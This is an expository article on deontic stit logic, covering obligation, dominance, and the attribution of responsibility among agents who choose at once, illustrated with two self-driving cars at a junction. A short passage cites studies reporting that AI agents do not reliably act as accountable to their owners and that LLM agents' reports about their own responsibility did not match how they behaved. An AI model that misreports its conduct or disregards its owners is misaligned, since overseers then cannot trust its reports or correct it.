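# What an agent ought to do when the outcome also depends on others: logics of agency, obligation and responsibility

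## The problem of choosing when others choose too

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Part of it concerns what agents, meaning anything that chooses among acts, ought to do when none of them controls the result alone. Researchers in this area also study what each agent is responsible for afterwards. Philosophers began this work with human beings in mind, and computer scientists now apply it to software that makes choices, such as the program that drives a car.

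### Two cars at a junction

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow, with no lights or signs. One car is heading west and the other north. Each can brake or go, and if both go they collide. A simpler version leaves out the chance that a braking car skids, and it gives the two cars one shared set of values, whereas Mu and Najib give each car its own payoffs. The shared values, invented for illustration, are 6 if both cars brake, 10 if exactly one brakes, and −100 if neither does.

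| | Northbound car brakes | Northbound car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound car brakes | 6 | 10 |
| Westbound car goes | 10 | −100 |

Each number is a rating of the outcome as a whole. When both cars brake, they avoid a crash, but both lose time and one still has to move first. When only one brakes, the other crosses without delay.

The westbound car's best act depends on what the northbound car does. If the northbound car brakes, the westbound car does better to go, because going is worth 10 and braking only 6. If the northbound car goes, the westbound car does better to brake, because braking is worth 10 and going −100. The northbound car's best act depends in the same way on what the westbound car does.

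The cars have no conflict of interest, since each outcome in the table has the same value for both. But two outcomes are worth 10, and the cars may aim at different ones. If each tries to cross first, they crash, and if each gives way, the outcome is worth 6.

### Acts, states and expected value

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a standard vocabulary for such problems. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a condition that affects the result but that the agent does not control. An outcome is what results from an act in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the terms with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it, and the states are rain and no rain. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has value 5, getting wet has value 0, and staying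 dry without the umbrella has value 10.

The expected value of an act (decision theorists usually say "expected utility") is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has expected value 5, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it whether or not it rains. Leaving it has expected value 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A walker who maximizes expected value therefore takes the umbrella.

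Dominance is a more cautious way to compare acts. Bartha (2002), reviewing the philosopher John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, defines one act as dominating another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and strictly better in some. Neither of the walker's acts dominates the other, since the umbrella helps in rain and hinders otherwise. If the umbrella weighed nothing, a dry walk would have value 10 with or without it. Taking it would then dominate leaving it, and the walker could ignore the forecast.

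Dominance requires only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. Expected value also requires probabilities and numerical values for the outcomes. The Stanford article shows that the sizes of these values matter by changing the walker's values to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. Anyone who applies expected value to the junction therefore has to justify the figure of −100, because ranking a crash as the worst outcome is not enough.

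Because dominance uses so little information, it often gives no verdict. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, discusses a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live. If they block the wrong one, all ten die, and if they block neither, only one dies. No act dominates another here. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking either one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so blocking neither has the highest expected value, even though the rescuers can be certain that some other act would turn out better. What an agent ought to do given its information can therefore differ from what it ought to do if it knew the facts.

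Dominance reasoning also goes wrong, or at least becomes controversial, when an agent's act is linked to the state. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor whose forecasts are 90 per cent accurate has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either state, so it dominates. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. It favours taking the closed box alone, because doing so is a sign that the million is inside. Causal decision theory counts only what the act can affect, so it favours taking both. A similar link can arise at the junction, because two cars that run the same software may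 well choose alike, in which case one car's choice is evidence about the other's.

### When the state is another agent's choice

The walker's states are kinds of weather, while the westbound car's states are the northbound car's possible acts. Following Horty, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, treat the states facing any agent as the possible combinations of choices by all the others. If there is one other car with two possible acts, there are two states, and if there are ten such cars, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

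Another agent's choice fits the ordinary definition of a state because it is outside the chooser's control, but it differs from the weather. The walker's expectations don't affect the chance of rain, whereas a sensible forecast of what the northbound driver will do has to account for what that driver expects the westbound driver to do. The table gives no probability for either act, and it is not obvious where one would come from.

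The table is also coarse because it omits speed, road surface, passengers and the option of slowing down without stopping. Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that an agent may rationally rely on a simplified description of its choice to the extent that it has good reason to believe a full description would give the same answer. The junction table would probably fail that test on a real road, where braking cars sometimes fail to stop, but its purpose is to distinguish the concepts.

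The shared values are a more serious simplification. In the framework of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, as in Horty's, each complete course of events has one value for the whole group. That value could be total or average welfare, or a measure that also counts how fairly welfare is spread. Bartha objects that only a utilitarian is entitled to this assumption. It excludes cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent does better for itself by an act that makes both worse off when both choose it. Bartha would let the value of an outcome vary from agent to agent, as Mu and Najib do. In their numerical example, braking is worth 3 to the westbound car and 1 to the northbound car, not braking is worth 2 and 3 respectively, and a crash subtracts 3 and 1.

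Bartha's objection correctly limits the scope of the results. The assumption that all agents share a single set of values is realistic when one designer sets the goals of every machine involved, but much less so when rival firms set them. The assumption usefully isolates one difficulty, which is that agents with the same values can still fail to coordinate.

### Three questions about one outcome

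Suppose both drivers go and their cars collide. We can ask what each driver brought about, what each ought to have done, and what each is responsible for now that the crash has happened.

None of the answers is simple. Neither car made the crash certain by going, because the other could still have braked, but together they did. If the westbound car had known that the northbound car would go, it ought to have braked, but it did not know. Either car could have prevented the crash, which some people will take to show that both are responsible and others will take as an excuse for each. Mu and Najib separate the backward-looking problem of how to divide responsibility for what happened from the forward-looking problem of how agents should choose if they know how that division works. They also think it reasonable to hold the more capable car more responsible for the collision if both take the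 same gamble on not braking but only one can stop with certainty.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give a case, modelled on the 1982 film *The Verdict*, in which the three answers differ for a single person. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient's stomach is empty. The patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the chart has the time wrong. The anaesthetist trusts the chart and gives the drug, and the patient dies. She caused the death. Given what she believed, she ought to have given the drug, although on the facts she ought to have withheld it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen do not think her culpable, because her false belief was justified. A theory would get her case wrong if it inferred blame directly from causation, or if it inferred from her innocence that she had no part in the death.

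Designers of AI systems have practical reasons to want the three answers separately. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen want formal definitions so that software can help test the ethical behaviour of AI, either by deriving consequences from stated rules or by checking a model of the system against them. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) is aimed at autonomous vehicles and assistive robots. Such a machine may face conflicting rules, so that every available act breaks one of them, and its beliefs about which rules apply may be unreliable. It needs a way to pick the least serious violation.

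*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people tend to treat an AI agent's owner as the responsible party, but that the agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. When agents trigger one another's behaviour, it is hard to work out how responsibility is divided among owners, users and designers. Jiang and Naumov argue in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) that being able to hold at least one party responsible for an automated decision fosters accountability and trust.

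Results alone will not settle such matters. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares pairs of people with language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions. The agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found between people. Their reports about responsibility also had little connection with how they had compromised. A designer who looked only at the average outcome, or just asked the agents, would have misjudged how the pairs worked.

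### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

English uses "ought" both to judge a situation and to direct an agent. Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, illustrates the difference with Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, job and health insurance and now needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If there is any justice, Larry ought to win the lottery, but "win the lottery" doesn't answer him if he asks what he ought to do. The "ought" in his question determines what others should advise him to do and what he should decide to do. It applies only to actions within his power, and he is accountable if he fails to do them. Winning the lottery meets none of these conditions.

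The junction example has the same gap. It ought to be that exactly one car brakes, since that happens in the two best outcomes. But neither car can ensure this alone, because whichever act one car chooses, the other car's act settles whether exactly one of them brakes. So a correct judgement about the best outcome does not yet determine what either car ought to do.

An obligation also belongs to a particular agent. *Ought and agency* (Skibra 2022) retells an example from Gilbert Harman and Peter Geach in which Tom has promised Bill a dance but has ignored him all evening. Tom ought to dance with Bill, but it sounds wrong to say that Bill ought to dance with Tom, even though it would be the same dance.

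Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Bernard Williams, have denied that any deep difference lies behind these examples, though Williams seems later to have changed his mind. On their view, "Jim ought to jam" means only that it ought to be that Jim jams. There is some grammatical support for this, because "ought" can work like "seem": "the meeting ought to start at noon" means the same as "it ought to be that the meeting starts at noon". Schroeder grants that every sentence about what a person ought to do can be read this way, but argues that many can also be read another way, with "ought" relating an agent to an action. Skibra gives "ought" a single meaning and attributes the difference to the words that follow it, where an extra element marks someone as the agent of what is to happen.

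The choice between Schroeder and Skibra affects how a logician writes the formulas. Skibra's proposal is close to placing an operator for obligation in front of an operator for agency. Either way, the logic has to specify which results are within an agent's power, and possibility alone is too weak a test. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) gives the example of a lunar eclipse, which is possible but which nobody ought to bring about. To exclude the eclipse while keeping the dance, a logic needs a definition of what an agent's own choice can guarantee. The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, provides one.

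## Defining what one agent brings about, 1969 to 1995

Anselm of Canterbury expressed the idea behind stit around 1100, when he wrote that anyone who does something either makes something so or makes something not so. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces this idea into the twentieth century and credits the logician Brian Chellas with the first version to have an explicit semantics, a rule for when "the agent sees to it that A" is true. Under Chellas's 1969 rule, the sentence is true if A holds in every possible world "under the control of" the agent or "responsive to" its action.

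Belnap objected that Chellas never explained these phrases. During the 1970s several logicians used two relations between worlds instead of one, the first for what an action is enough to produce and the second for what would not have happened without it. Belnap thought they left the relations as obscure as before. He found it more intuitive to start, as Lennart Åqvist did, by picturing agency on a tree of moves like the ones game theorists draw.

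Belnap also opposed the view, which many philosophers took from Donald Davidson, that an action is a kind of event. In his phrase, this view makes the agent "a wart on the skin of an action". His technical objection was that sentences about action also occur inside longer sentences, such as "Jones refrained from buttering the toast", and that events, unlike sentences, have no negations. An operator that turns one sentence into another can go inside a further operator. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff 1993) uses this to define refraining from seeing to it that A as seeing to it that one does not see to it that A. In its example, from *The Three Musketeers*, d'Artagnan's father tells him never to sell an old yellow horse. The father wants more than for no sale to happen; he wants d'Artagnan to rule out the sale by his own choice. Horty later built his obligation operator on sentences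 of this kind.

### The tree and the choices in it

The model starts with moments, ordered from earlier to later in a tree that branches only towards the future, so a moment may have many continuations but only one past. A history is a complete path through the tree. Several histories can pass through one moment, and "there will be a crash" may be true on one of them and false on another, so logicians evaluate every sentence at a moment on a history. A sentence is settled at a moment if it is true on every history that passes through that moment.

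At each moment, an agent's possible choices divide the histories passing through that moment into choice cells, with every history in exactly one cell. To act is to select one cell and so exclude the histories in the others. The agent can't select a single history within the cell, because which one occurs also depends on other agents and chance. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, points out that "choice" in this sense implies nothing about intentions or about how the agent reached its decision.

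At the junction, four histories are enough for a first model:

| History | Westbound car | Northbound car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | brakes | brakes | no crash |
| h2 | brakes | goes | no crash |
| h3 | goes | brakes | no crash |
| h4 | goes | goes | crash |

The westbound car's cells are {h1, h2} for braking and {h3, h4} for going. The northbound car's cells are {h1, h3} for braking and {h2, h4} for going. A fuller tree would have many histories for each row, because histories also differ in things the cars' choices don't determine, such as next week's weather.

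The cells must meet two conditions. The first is called no choice between undivided histories. Two histories are undivided at a moment if they share some later moment, and they must then lie in the same cell for every agent. Suppose both cars brake, and a mile further on the westbound car can turn left or right. The history in which it turns left and the history in which it turns right share moments after the first junction, so nothing the car does at the first junction can separate them.

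The second condition, the independence of agents, requires that for any selection of one choice cell per agent at a moment, at least one history lies in all the selected cells. At the junction, this means that all four rows of the table are possible.

### Three versions of the operator

The version that most logicians now use bears Chellas's name, because Horty and Belnap saw it as an analogue of his operator from 1969:

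- *Chellas operator:* at moment m on history h, agent a sees to it that A exactly when A is true at m on every history in a's choice cell containing h.

This definition replaces Chellas's vague talk of control with something a reader can check on a diagram. It also has an odd consequence. If it is snowing on every history through the moment, then each car "sees to it" that it is snowing, whatever it does. Franz von Kutschera in 1986 and Horty in 1989 independently proposed a stricter operator, which Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, went on to study in detail:

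- *Deliberative operator:* at m on h, agent a sees to it that A exactly when the Chellas condition holds and A is false at m on at least one history through m.

The name "deliberative" goes back to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about what could turn out otherwise. The deliberative operator and Chellas's operator can each be defined from the other, given a way to say that something is settled. For example, an agent sees to A in Chellas's sense when either it sees to A deliberatively or A is settled.

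The deliberative operator is closer to ordinary speech, but logicians often prefer Chellas's because its laws are simpler. In Chellas's sense, an agent that sees to it that A also sees to everything that follows from A, but this law fails for the deliberative operator. Suppose it is snowing and a car avoids a crash by braking. The car deliberatively sees to it that there is no crash, but not that there is either no crash or snow, because the snow makes that true whatever the car does.

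Belnap and Perloff's own operator, introduced in 1988 and known as the achievement operator, links a result to the earlier choice that secured it. It requires clock times shared across histories, so that one can compare simultaneous moments on different histories. In Belnap and Perloff's 1993 statement, an agent sees to it that A at a moment m if some earlier moment, the witness, meets two conditions. First, A is settled at every moment that has the same clock time as m and is compatible with what the agent chose at the witness. Second, A is not settled at some other moment that has the same clock time as m and was still possible at the witness.

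For example, a minute after the westbound car has braked, the road is free of wreckage, and the car has seen to this in the achievement sense. The witness is the moment when it braked, and if it had gone instead, there might now be wreckage on the road. By the time of the result, the truth of the achievement sentence no longer varies between histories. The Chellas and deliberative operators apply at the moment of choice, when different histories through that moment still contain different acts.

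### What each car guarantees, and what only both can

If the westbound car brakes, its cell is {h1, h2}, and neither history contains a crash. It therefore sees to it that there is no crash. It does so in the deliberative sense too, because a crash was possible, on h4. If the westbound car goes, its cell is {h3, h4}, with a crash on h4 but not on h3, so it guarantees neither a crash nor its absence. On h3 it crosses safely, but only the northbound car, by braking, has seen to it that there is no crash.

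On h4 the cars collide, but neither has seen to it alone. To describe what they do together, the theory assigns choice cells to groups. A group's cell is the intersection of its members' cells, that is, the set of histories compatible with all their acts. If both cars go, their cell as a group is the intersection of {h3, h4} and {h2, h4}, which is {h4}, so together they see to the crash. Adding members to a group never enlarges its cells, so the expanded group controls at least as much as the original.

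Ability can be defined in the terms already introduced. An agent is able to see to it that A if it does see to it that A on some history through the moment. Equivalently, the agent has at least one choice cell in which A is true throughout. Each car can prevent a crash, but neither can cause one alone. Together, the two cars can also ensure that exactly one of them brakes, which neither can do alone.

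These definitions require a strict guarantee, because the operators depend on which histories exist and not on how probable they are. Suppose we put back the chance that a braking car skids, so that on some history the westbound car brakes, the northbound car goes and they collide anyway. Braking then no longer sees to it that there is no crash, and the westbound car can no longer prevent one, even if such a skid happens once in a million times.

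A group can also see to an outcome even if one of its members contributes nothing to it. On h2 the pair sees to it that there is no crash, although the northbound car simply drove straight on. Belnap and Perloff therefore distinguish plain joint agency from strict joint agency, in which every participant is essential. The pair's agency in the crash on h4 is strict, because neither car's act alone would have guaranteed the crash.

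Groups also make the logic much harder to compute with. Canavotto reports the main results, which came later. For individual agents, a procedure can always decide whether a formula is true in some model, though with two or more agents it may take exponentially long. Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2008 that no such procedure exists for three or more agents once the language can describe what any group sees to. Logicians can recover one by restricting the groups, for instance to single agents and the group of all agents.

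### Independence, weak and strong

Belnap called the independence of agents both "fierce" and "banal". It is fierce because it implies that two agents can never face the same real choice at the same moment. If both had the cells K and L, independence would allow one agent to select K and the other L, but no history lies in both. For example, if two drivers want the one free parking space, "taking the space" cannot be an act open to each of them, because they can't both take it. The modeller has to describe the acts as attempts and let the combination determine who succeeds.

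It is banal because it covers only simultaneous choices. It would be strange for one choice to restrict another when neither comes first. Earlier acts can still remove later options. In one case Belnap and Perloff take from Dumas, the Count de Wardes kidnaps Madame Bonacieux and so sees to it that she does not keep her rendezvous.

A more surprising consequence is that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. The proof for the deliberative operator is short. Suppose that by choosing cell K, the westbound car guarantees that the northbound car sees to it that A. Take any history h through the moment, and let L be the northbound car's cell containing h. By independence, some history lies in both K and L. On that history the northbound car sees to it that A, so A is true throughout L, including on h. Since h was arbitrary, A is true on every history through the moment, which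 means A is settled. This contradicts the supposition, because an agent cannot deliberatively see to something that is settled.

Chellas thought it "bizarre to deny" that one agent can see to it that another does something. Belnap and Perloff, who prove the corresponding result for the achievement operator, agree that people talk this way but argue that they usually mean something else. When Queen Anne orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, she sees to it that he has an obligation to retrieve them, but she does not guarantee that he will. Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that Monsieur Bonacieux either agrees to spy on his wife or returns to his cell, but Bonacieux chooses which. This analysis seems right for orders and threats, which people can defy.

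It also gives a reasonable account of cases where one agent fully controls another. Canavotto imagines that Beth plants a device in Alice's brain that later forces her to pull a trigger. At that moment Alice has only one choice cell, so she sees to nothing in the deliberative sense.

All of this uses weak independence, which concerns only which combinations of choices are possible. It leaves open what the northbound car would have done if the westbound car had chosen differently. Horty adopts a stronger, counterfactual form, under which the other agents would still have made the same choices if one agent had chosen otherwise. Suppose both cars go and crash. Under weak independence, the westbound car could have braked on h1 or on h2, so the outcome might have been worth 6 or 10. Under strong independence, the outcome would have been worth 10 if the westbound car had braked, because the northbound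 car would still have gone.

Horty's theory of obligation needs the stronger form because it compares one agent's acts while holding the other agents' choices fixed. The argument for the stronger form is that simultaneous choices cannot influence each other, which is persuasive for two strangers at a junction but less so for agents that share a program or exchange messages. Horty also assumed, as a first approximation, that the other agents' choices are the only outside influences on the result. Some chance events are easy to include, such as the toss of a coin at the moment of choice. The coin behaves much like another agent, because either face is compatible with either act and it would presumably have landed the same way whichever act the agent chose.

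Strong independence does not extend to agents who move in turn. In an example by Canavotto and Eric Pacuit, David picks Max to flip a coin and then bets on heads. Max has one coin with two heads and one with two tails, and he always flips the one that makes David lose. If David had bet on tails, he would still have lost, because Max would have switched coins. The tree alone does not imply this, since it also contains a history on which David bets on tails, Max flips the coin with two tails, and David wins. Canavotto and Pacuit therefore mark the acts that depart from an agent's usual behaviour and ignore them when they evaluate the counterfactual.

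### Kinds of action and causal contribution

People cause many results that they do not guarantee. In an example from Canavotto, Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, standing next to her, is too frightened to knock her arm aside. Because Beth could have diverted the shot, Alice's choice cell contains a history on which Dan lives. Alice therefore did not see to it that Dan died, even though she caused his death.

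One could defend the standard model by giving Alice a more specific act, such as shooting in a way that nobody can stop. Canavotto prefers to accept that standard stit applies only where agents do not interfere with one another, and to extend it. She also notes that a choice cell represents a particular act at a particular moment, and that the model cannot group acts by kind. It can represent Ann breaking a glass, but not that she broke it by dropping it, or that Bob dropped one too and his survived. At the junction, "brakes" appears in both cars' columns of the table, but nothing in the formal model marks the two acts as alike.

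Alexandru Baltag, Canavotto and Sonja Smets fill both gaps with two additions. They label acts with action types, such as "Alice's shooting Dan", and introduce a relation of opposing between types. One type opposes another when performing the first would generally interfere with the second. For example, Beth's hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting Dan. Independence still holds because Beth can make Alice's act fail but cannot prevent her from performing it. Alice counts as shooting even if Beth spoils her aim.

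With these additions they define two kinds of test. The first identifies expected results. A is an expected result of an act if A comes true on every history on which the agent performs the act and nothing opposes it. The second kind, borrowed from the law, determines whether the act actually contributed to A. An act passes the but-for test if A happened but would not have happened had the agent done anything else while everyone else acted as they did. It passes the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set") if it belongs to a set of acts actually performed that together guaranteed A, but would not have done so if any one of them were removed.

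An agent is potentially responsible for A if A happens, was not settled and was an expected result of its act. A potentially responsible agent that had an alternative is strongly responsible if its act passes the but-for test, and plainly responsible if its act passes the NESS test. Alice is responsible for Dan's death in all three senses. Beth's standing still passes both causal tests, since Dan would have lived had she moved, but she is not responsible in any of the three senses because death is not an expected result of standing still. Canavotto notes that this agrees with Anglo-American criminal law, under which a bystander without a special duty is not liable for failing to act.

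The verdicts for groups are harder to accept. If Alice and Carl push Dan off a cliff, and neither push would have been enough alone, the pair is responsible in all three senses but neither Alice nor Carl is responsible in any. The crash at the junction has the same form. Neither car is individually responsible, because a car that goes without interference gets across, so a crash is not an expected result of going. Yet each car's going passes the but-for test, and many people would blame both for taking the risk.

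Much also depends on the modeller's choice of which types oppose which. Canavotto regards this as an advantage because it separates telling a causal story from defending it, and people do argue about causal stories in court. She is more troubled that the definitions can make agents responsible for results that have nothing to do with what they were doing. If the sound of Alice's shot is enough to make Beth faint, for example, Alice is responsible for the fainting too. To fix this, Canavotto suggests representing the goals of actions, which neither the original model nor the refinement does.

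## Horty's dominance ought, 1996 to 2001

The stit operators describe what a choice guarantees, but not whether the agent ought to make it. Horty added obligation to the theory between 1996 and 2001, the year he published *Agency and Deontic Logic*. He first formalized the view, which he named after Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, that saying an agent ought to do something means only that it ought to be the case that the agent does it. He then gave a counterexample to this view and replaced it with an account based on dominance.

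### Obligation from the best histories

The older view needs a test for what ought to be, and Horty supplied one by giving each history a value. According to *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, it ought to be that A if A is true on every highest-valued history through the moment. "Anne ought to study" then means "it ought to be that Anne sees to it that she studies", where "sees to it" is the Chellas operator.

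This analysis already handles cases like Luckless Larry's. In an example from the notes, Albert can coast (value 2) or try his hardest, in which case he either wins a medal (value 8) or performs well without winning (value 5). On the best history he wins, so it ought to be that he wins. But none of his choices guarantees a win, so it is false that he ought to see to it that he wins. He ought to see to it that he tries his hardest, because he does so on the best history.

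The last verdict depends only on the history worth 8. It sounds right, but it would stand even if trying and failing were worth −1,000. Horty's gambling example shows the problem. An agent has $5 and can keep it or stake it on a coin toss, ending with $10 on heads and nothing on tails. If the dollar amounts are the values, the best history is the one where she gambles and wins. On that history she sees to it that she gambles, so the older view implies that she ought to gamble. Few people would accept this, since keeping the money is worth 5 and gambling with a fair coin is also worth 5 on average. The odds don't affect the verdict, which would be the same if the coin came up heads once in a thousand tosses.

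The older view is wrong to rank histories, because the agent can only choose between cells. The cell for gambling contains a history worth 10 and a history worth 0, and she cannot choose the first without risking the second.

Bartha notices a flaw in the example. If the bookie's money counts as much as the gambler's, every outcome has the same total value, so a theory with shared values has no reason to prefer a win. He suggests replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that could bring either cheap energy or nuclear disaster. The junction can also be adapted. Suppose the westbound car is an ambulance, so that the outcome is worth only 5 if it waits while the other car drives through:

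| | Northbound car brakes | Northbound car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance brakes | 6 | 5 |
| Ambulance goes | 10 | −100 |

The best history is now the one where the ambulance goes and the other car brakes. The older view therefore requires the ambulance to go, however great the risk that the other driver goes too.

### Comparing acts state by state

To rank acts, Horty needed a way to compare sets of histories. He defined a set Y as at least as good as a set X if every history in Y has at least as high a value as every history in X. Y is better than X if, in addition, some history in Y has a higher value than some history in X.

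The simplest proposal would apply this comparison to whole choice cells. It removes the obligation to gamble, because the values 10 and 0 lie on either side of 5 and neither cell is at least as good as the other. But it also removes obligations that we would want to keep. In another example from *Session 10*, a student can study or slack while an administrator chooses between a tough and a lenient examiner. The values here are invented:

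| | Tough examiner | Lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Student studies | 4 | 8 |
| Student slacks | 1 | 5 |

Slacking under a lenient examiner (5) turns out better than studying under a tough one (4), so neither cell as a whole is at least as good as the other. Yet the student does better to study whichever examiner the administrator picks. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, and Horty built it into his definitions:

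1. *State:* a combination of choices by all the other agents, represented as the set of histories compatible with those choices.
2. *Weak dominance:* act K′ weakly dominates act K if, in every state, the histories that K′ leaves possible are at least as good as those that K leaves possible.
3. *Strong dominance:* K′ strongly dominates K if it weakly dominates K and is better in at least one state.
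4. *Optimal act:* an act that no other available act strongly dominates.
5. *Dominance ought (finitely many acts):* the agent ought to see to it that A if A is true on every history in every optimal act.

For the student, studying strongly dominates slacking, so it is the only optimal act and she ought to see to it that she studies. She ought to see to it that she passes only if studying guarantees a pass. The gambler has two optimal acts, so she has no obligation to gamble and none to refrain. The definition again uses the Chellas operator because its laws are simpler (*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, 2020).

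Whether one action dominates another depends on what counts as a state. *Session 10* shows how a poor choice of states can mislead, using another of Horty's examples, in which the states are passing and failing. Studying is worth 4 with a pass and 0 with a fail, while slacking is worth 6 with a pass and 2 with a fail, so slacking dominates. But studying makes a pass more likely. If the chance of passing is 0.8 for a student who studies and 0.1 for one who slacks, studying has an expected value of 3.2 and slacking only 2.4. Horty avoids this error by counting only the other agents' simultaneous choices as states, since under strong independence the agent's own act does not affect them.

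That restriction is slightly too strict. If the college draws the examiner by lot, no agent's choice separates the two columns of the table, and the student's obligation to study disappears. Treating the draw as another agent's choice, as with the coin toss earlier, restores the obligation.

### When no act is optimal

With infinitely many options there may be no optimal act. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. A history has value 1 if the first player wins and 0 otherwise. For the first player, naming 501 strongly dominates naming 500, because it wins if the opponent says 500 and does no worse against any other number. Every number is strongly dominated by its successor in the same way, so no act is optimal. Every optimal act then trivially guarantees A, whatever A is, and the first player would be obliged both to name a number above 1,000 and to name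 one below 10.

Horty's general clause avoids this. The agent ought to see to it that A if, for every available act K that does not guarantee A, there is another act K′ such that:

- K′ strongly dominates K;
- K′ guarantees A; and
- every act that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees A.

If A is "the player names a number above 1,000", every act that fails to guarantee A names a number of 1,000 or less. Naming 1,001 strongly dominates each of these acts, and only larger numbers, which also guarantee A, weakly dominate 1,001. So the player ought to name a number above 1,000. The third condition rules out arbitrary obligations. If A is "the player names an even number", naming 4 dominates naming 3, but naming 5 dominates naming 4, so the player has no obligation to name an even number.

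The same argument works for every other threshold. The player can meet any finite number of these obligations together, but no number exceeds every threshold, so every choice violates some obligation. This seems the right description of a game without a best move.

### The junction under two theories

In the original junction table, each car does better to go if the other brakes and to brake if the other goes. Neither act dominates, so both are optimal, and neither car has an obligation to brake or an obligation to go. Neither car has an obligation to avoid a crash either, because going is optimal and does not guarantee safety. These results stay the same if the value of a crash is lowered from −100 to −1,000,000.

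A small change elsewhere in the table does create an obligation. If braking took no time, so that the outcome was worth 10 whether one car braked or both did, braking would never be worse than going and would be far better when the other car goes. Each car then ought to brake. It is still false that it *ought to be* that the westbound car brakes, because on one of the three best histories it goes while the other car brakes. The gambler's case is the reverse, since it ought to be that she gambles but she has no obligation to do so, and neither kind of ought therefore implies the other.

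Horty also defined conditional obligations. To find out what an agent ought to do given B, we ignore the histories on which B is false and look for the acts that are optimal on the remaining histories. The westbound car ought to brake given that the northbound car goes, and ought to go given that the northbound car brakes. The obligation to brake does not become unconditional if the northbound car in fact goes, because the westbound car has no unconditional obligation to brake on any history.

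A second theory in the book, which Horty called "orthodox", does turn the other agent's actual choice into an obligation. It follows the usual practice of act utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. An act is right in the orthodox sense if no alternative would have been better given what the other agents in fact choose. The two theories give different verdicts on the same four histories:

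| What happens | Orthodox: westbound car ought to | Orthodox: northbound car ought to | Dominance: either car ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brake | go | go | neither |
| Only the westbound car brakes | brake | go | neither |
| Only the northbound car brakes | go | brake | neither |
| Both go | brake | brake | neither |

The first row, where both cars brake, is the awkward one for the orthodox theory. Each car ought to have gone, but if both had gone they would have crashed. This is not a contradiction, since each obligation holds the other car's braking fixed. But a driver could not use the theory as a guide, because whether the westbound car ought to brake depends on a choice the northbound driver is making at the same moment.

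The orthodox theory is more convincing as a standard for judging the outcome afterwards. After the crash in the last case, most people would agree that each driver ought to have braked, but under the dominance theory neither did anything wrong.

The theories differ more sharply on the miners' puzzle. To fit it into the framework, suppose that a foreman sends the miners down one of the shafts at the moment the rescuers place their sandbags. On every history, blocking the right shaft would save all ten miners, one more than blocking neither, so the orthodox theory implies that the rescuers ought to block a shaft and that blocking neither is certainly wrong. Under the dominance theory, given that the miners are in a particular shaft, the rescuers ought to block that shaft. They therefore ought to block a shaft in either case, but it does not follow that they ought to do so unconditionally, because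 blocking neither is also optimal. The dominance theory seems closer to good advice here, although it still cannot recommend blocking neither, which would save nine for certain.

### The laws of the operator

Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, give a complete list of axioms for obligations of this kind. The most important is that ought implies can, meaning that an agent ought to see to it that A only if it can see to it that A. The proof is short when the agent has finitely many acts. A chain of acts, each strongly dominating the one before, must then end, so at least one act is optimal. If the agent ought to see to it that A, that optimal act guarantees A, so the agent can see to it that A by performing it.

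It follows that an agent never has both an obligation to see to it that A and an obligation to see to it that not-A. If an agent ought to see to it that A and ought to see to it that B, it ought to see to it that both hold. Different agents' obligations are also consistent with one another, because the independence of agents lets them all take optimal acts together. This does not guarantee that the result is good for the group.

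A further axiom is that obligations are settled, meaning that if an agent ought to see to it that A on one history through a moment, it ought to do so on every history through that moment. The orthodox theory violates this axiom, as the table shows, because the obligations it assigns change from one history to another.

Two other laws are less welcome. First, whatever is settled is obligatory. If it is snowing on every history, every agent ought to see to it that it is snowing, just as every agent sees to it in Chellas's sense. Logicians can remove these empty obligations by defining a deliberative obligation to see to it that A, which also requires that A could turn out false.

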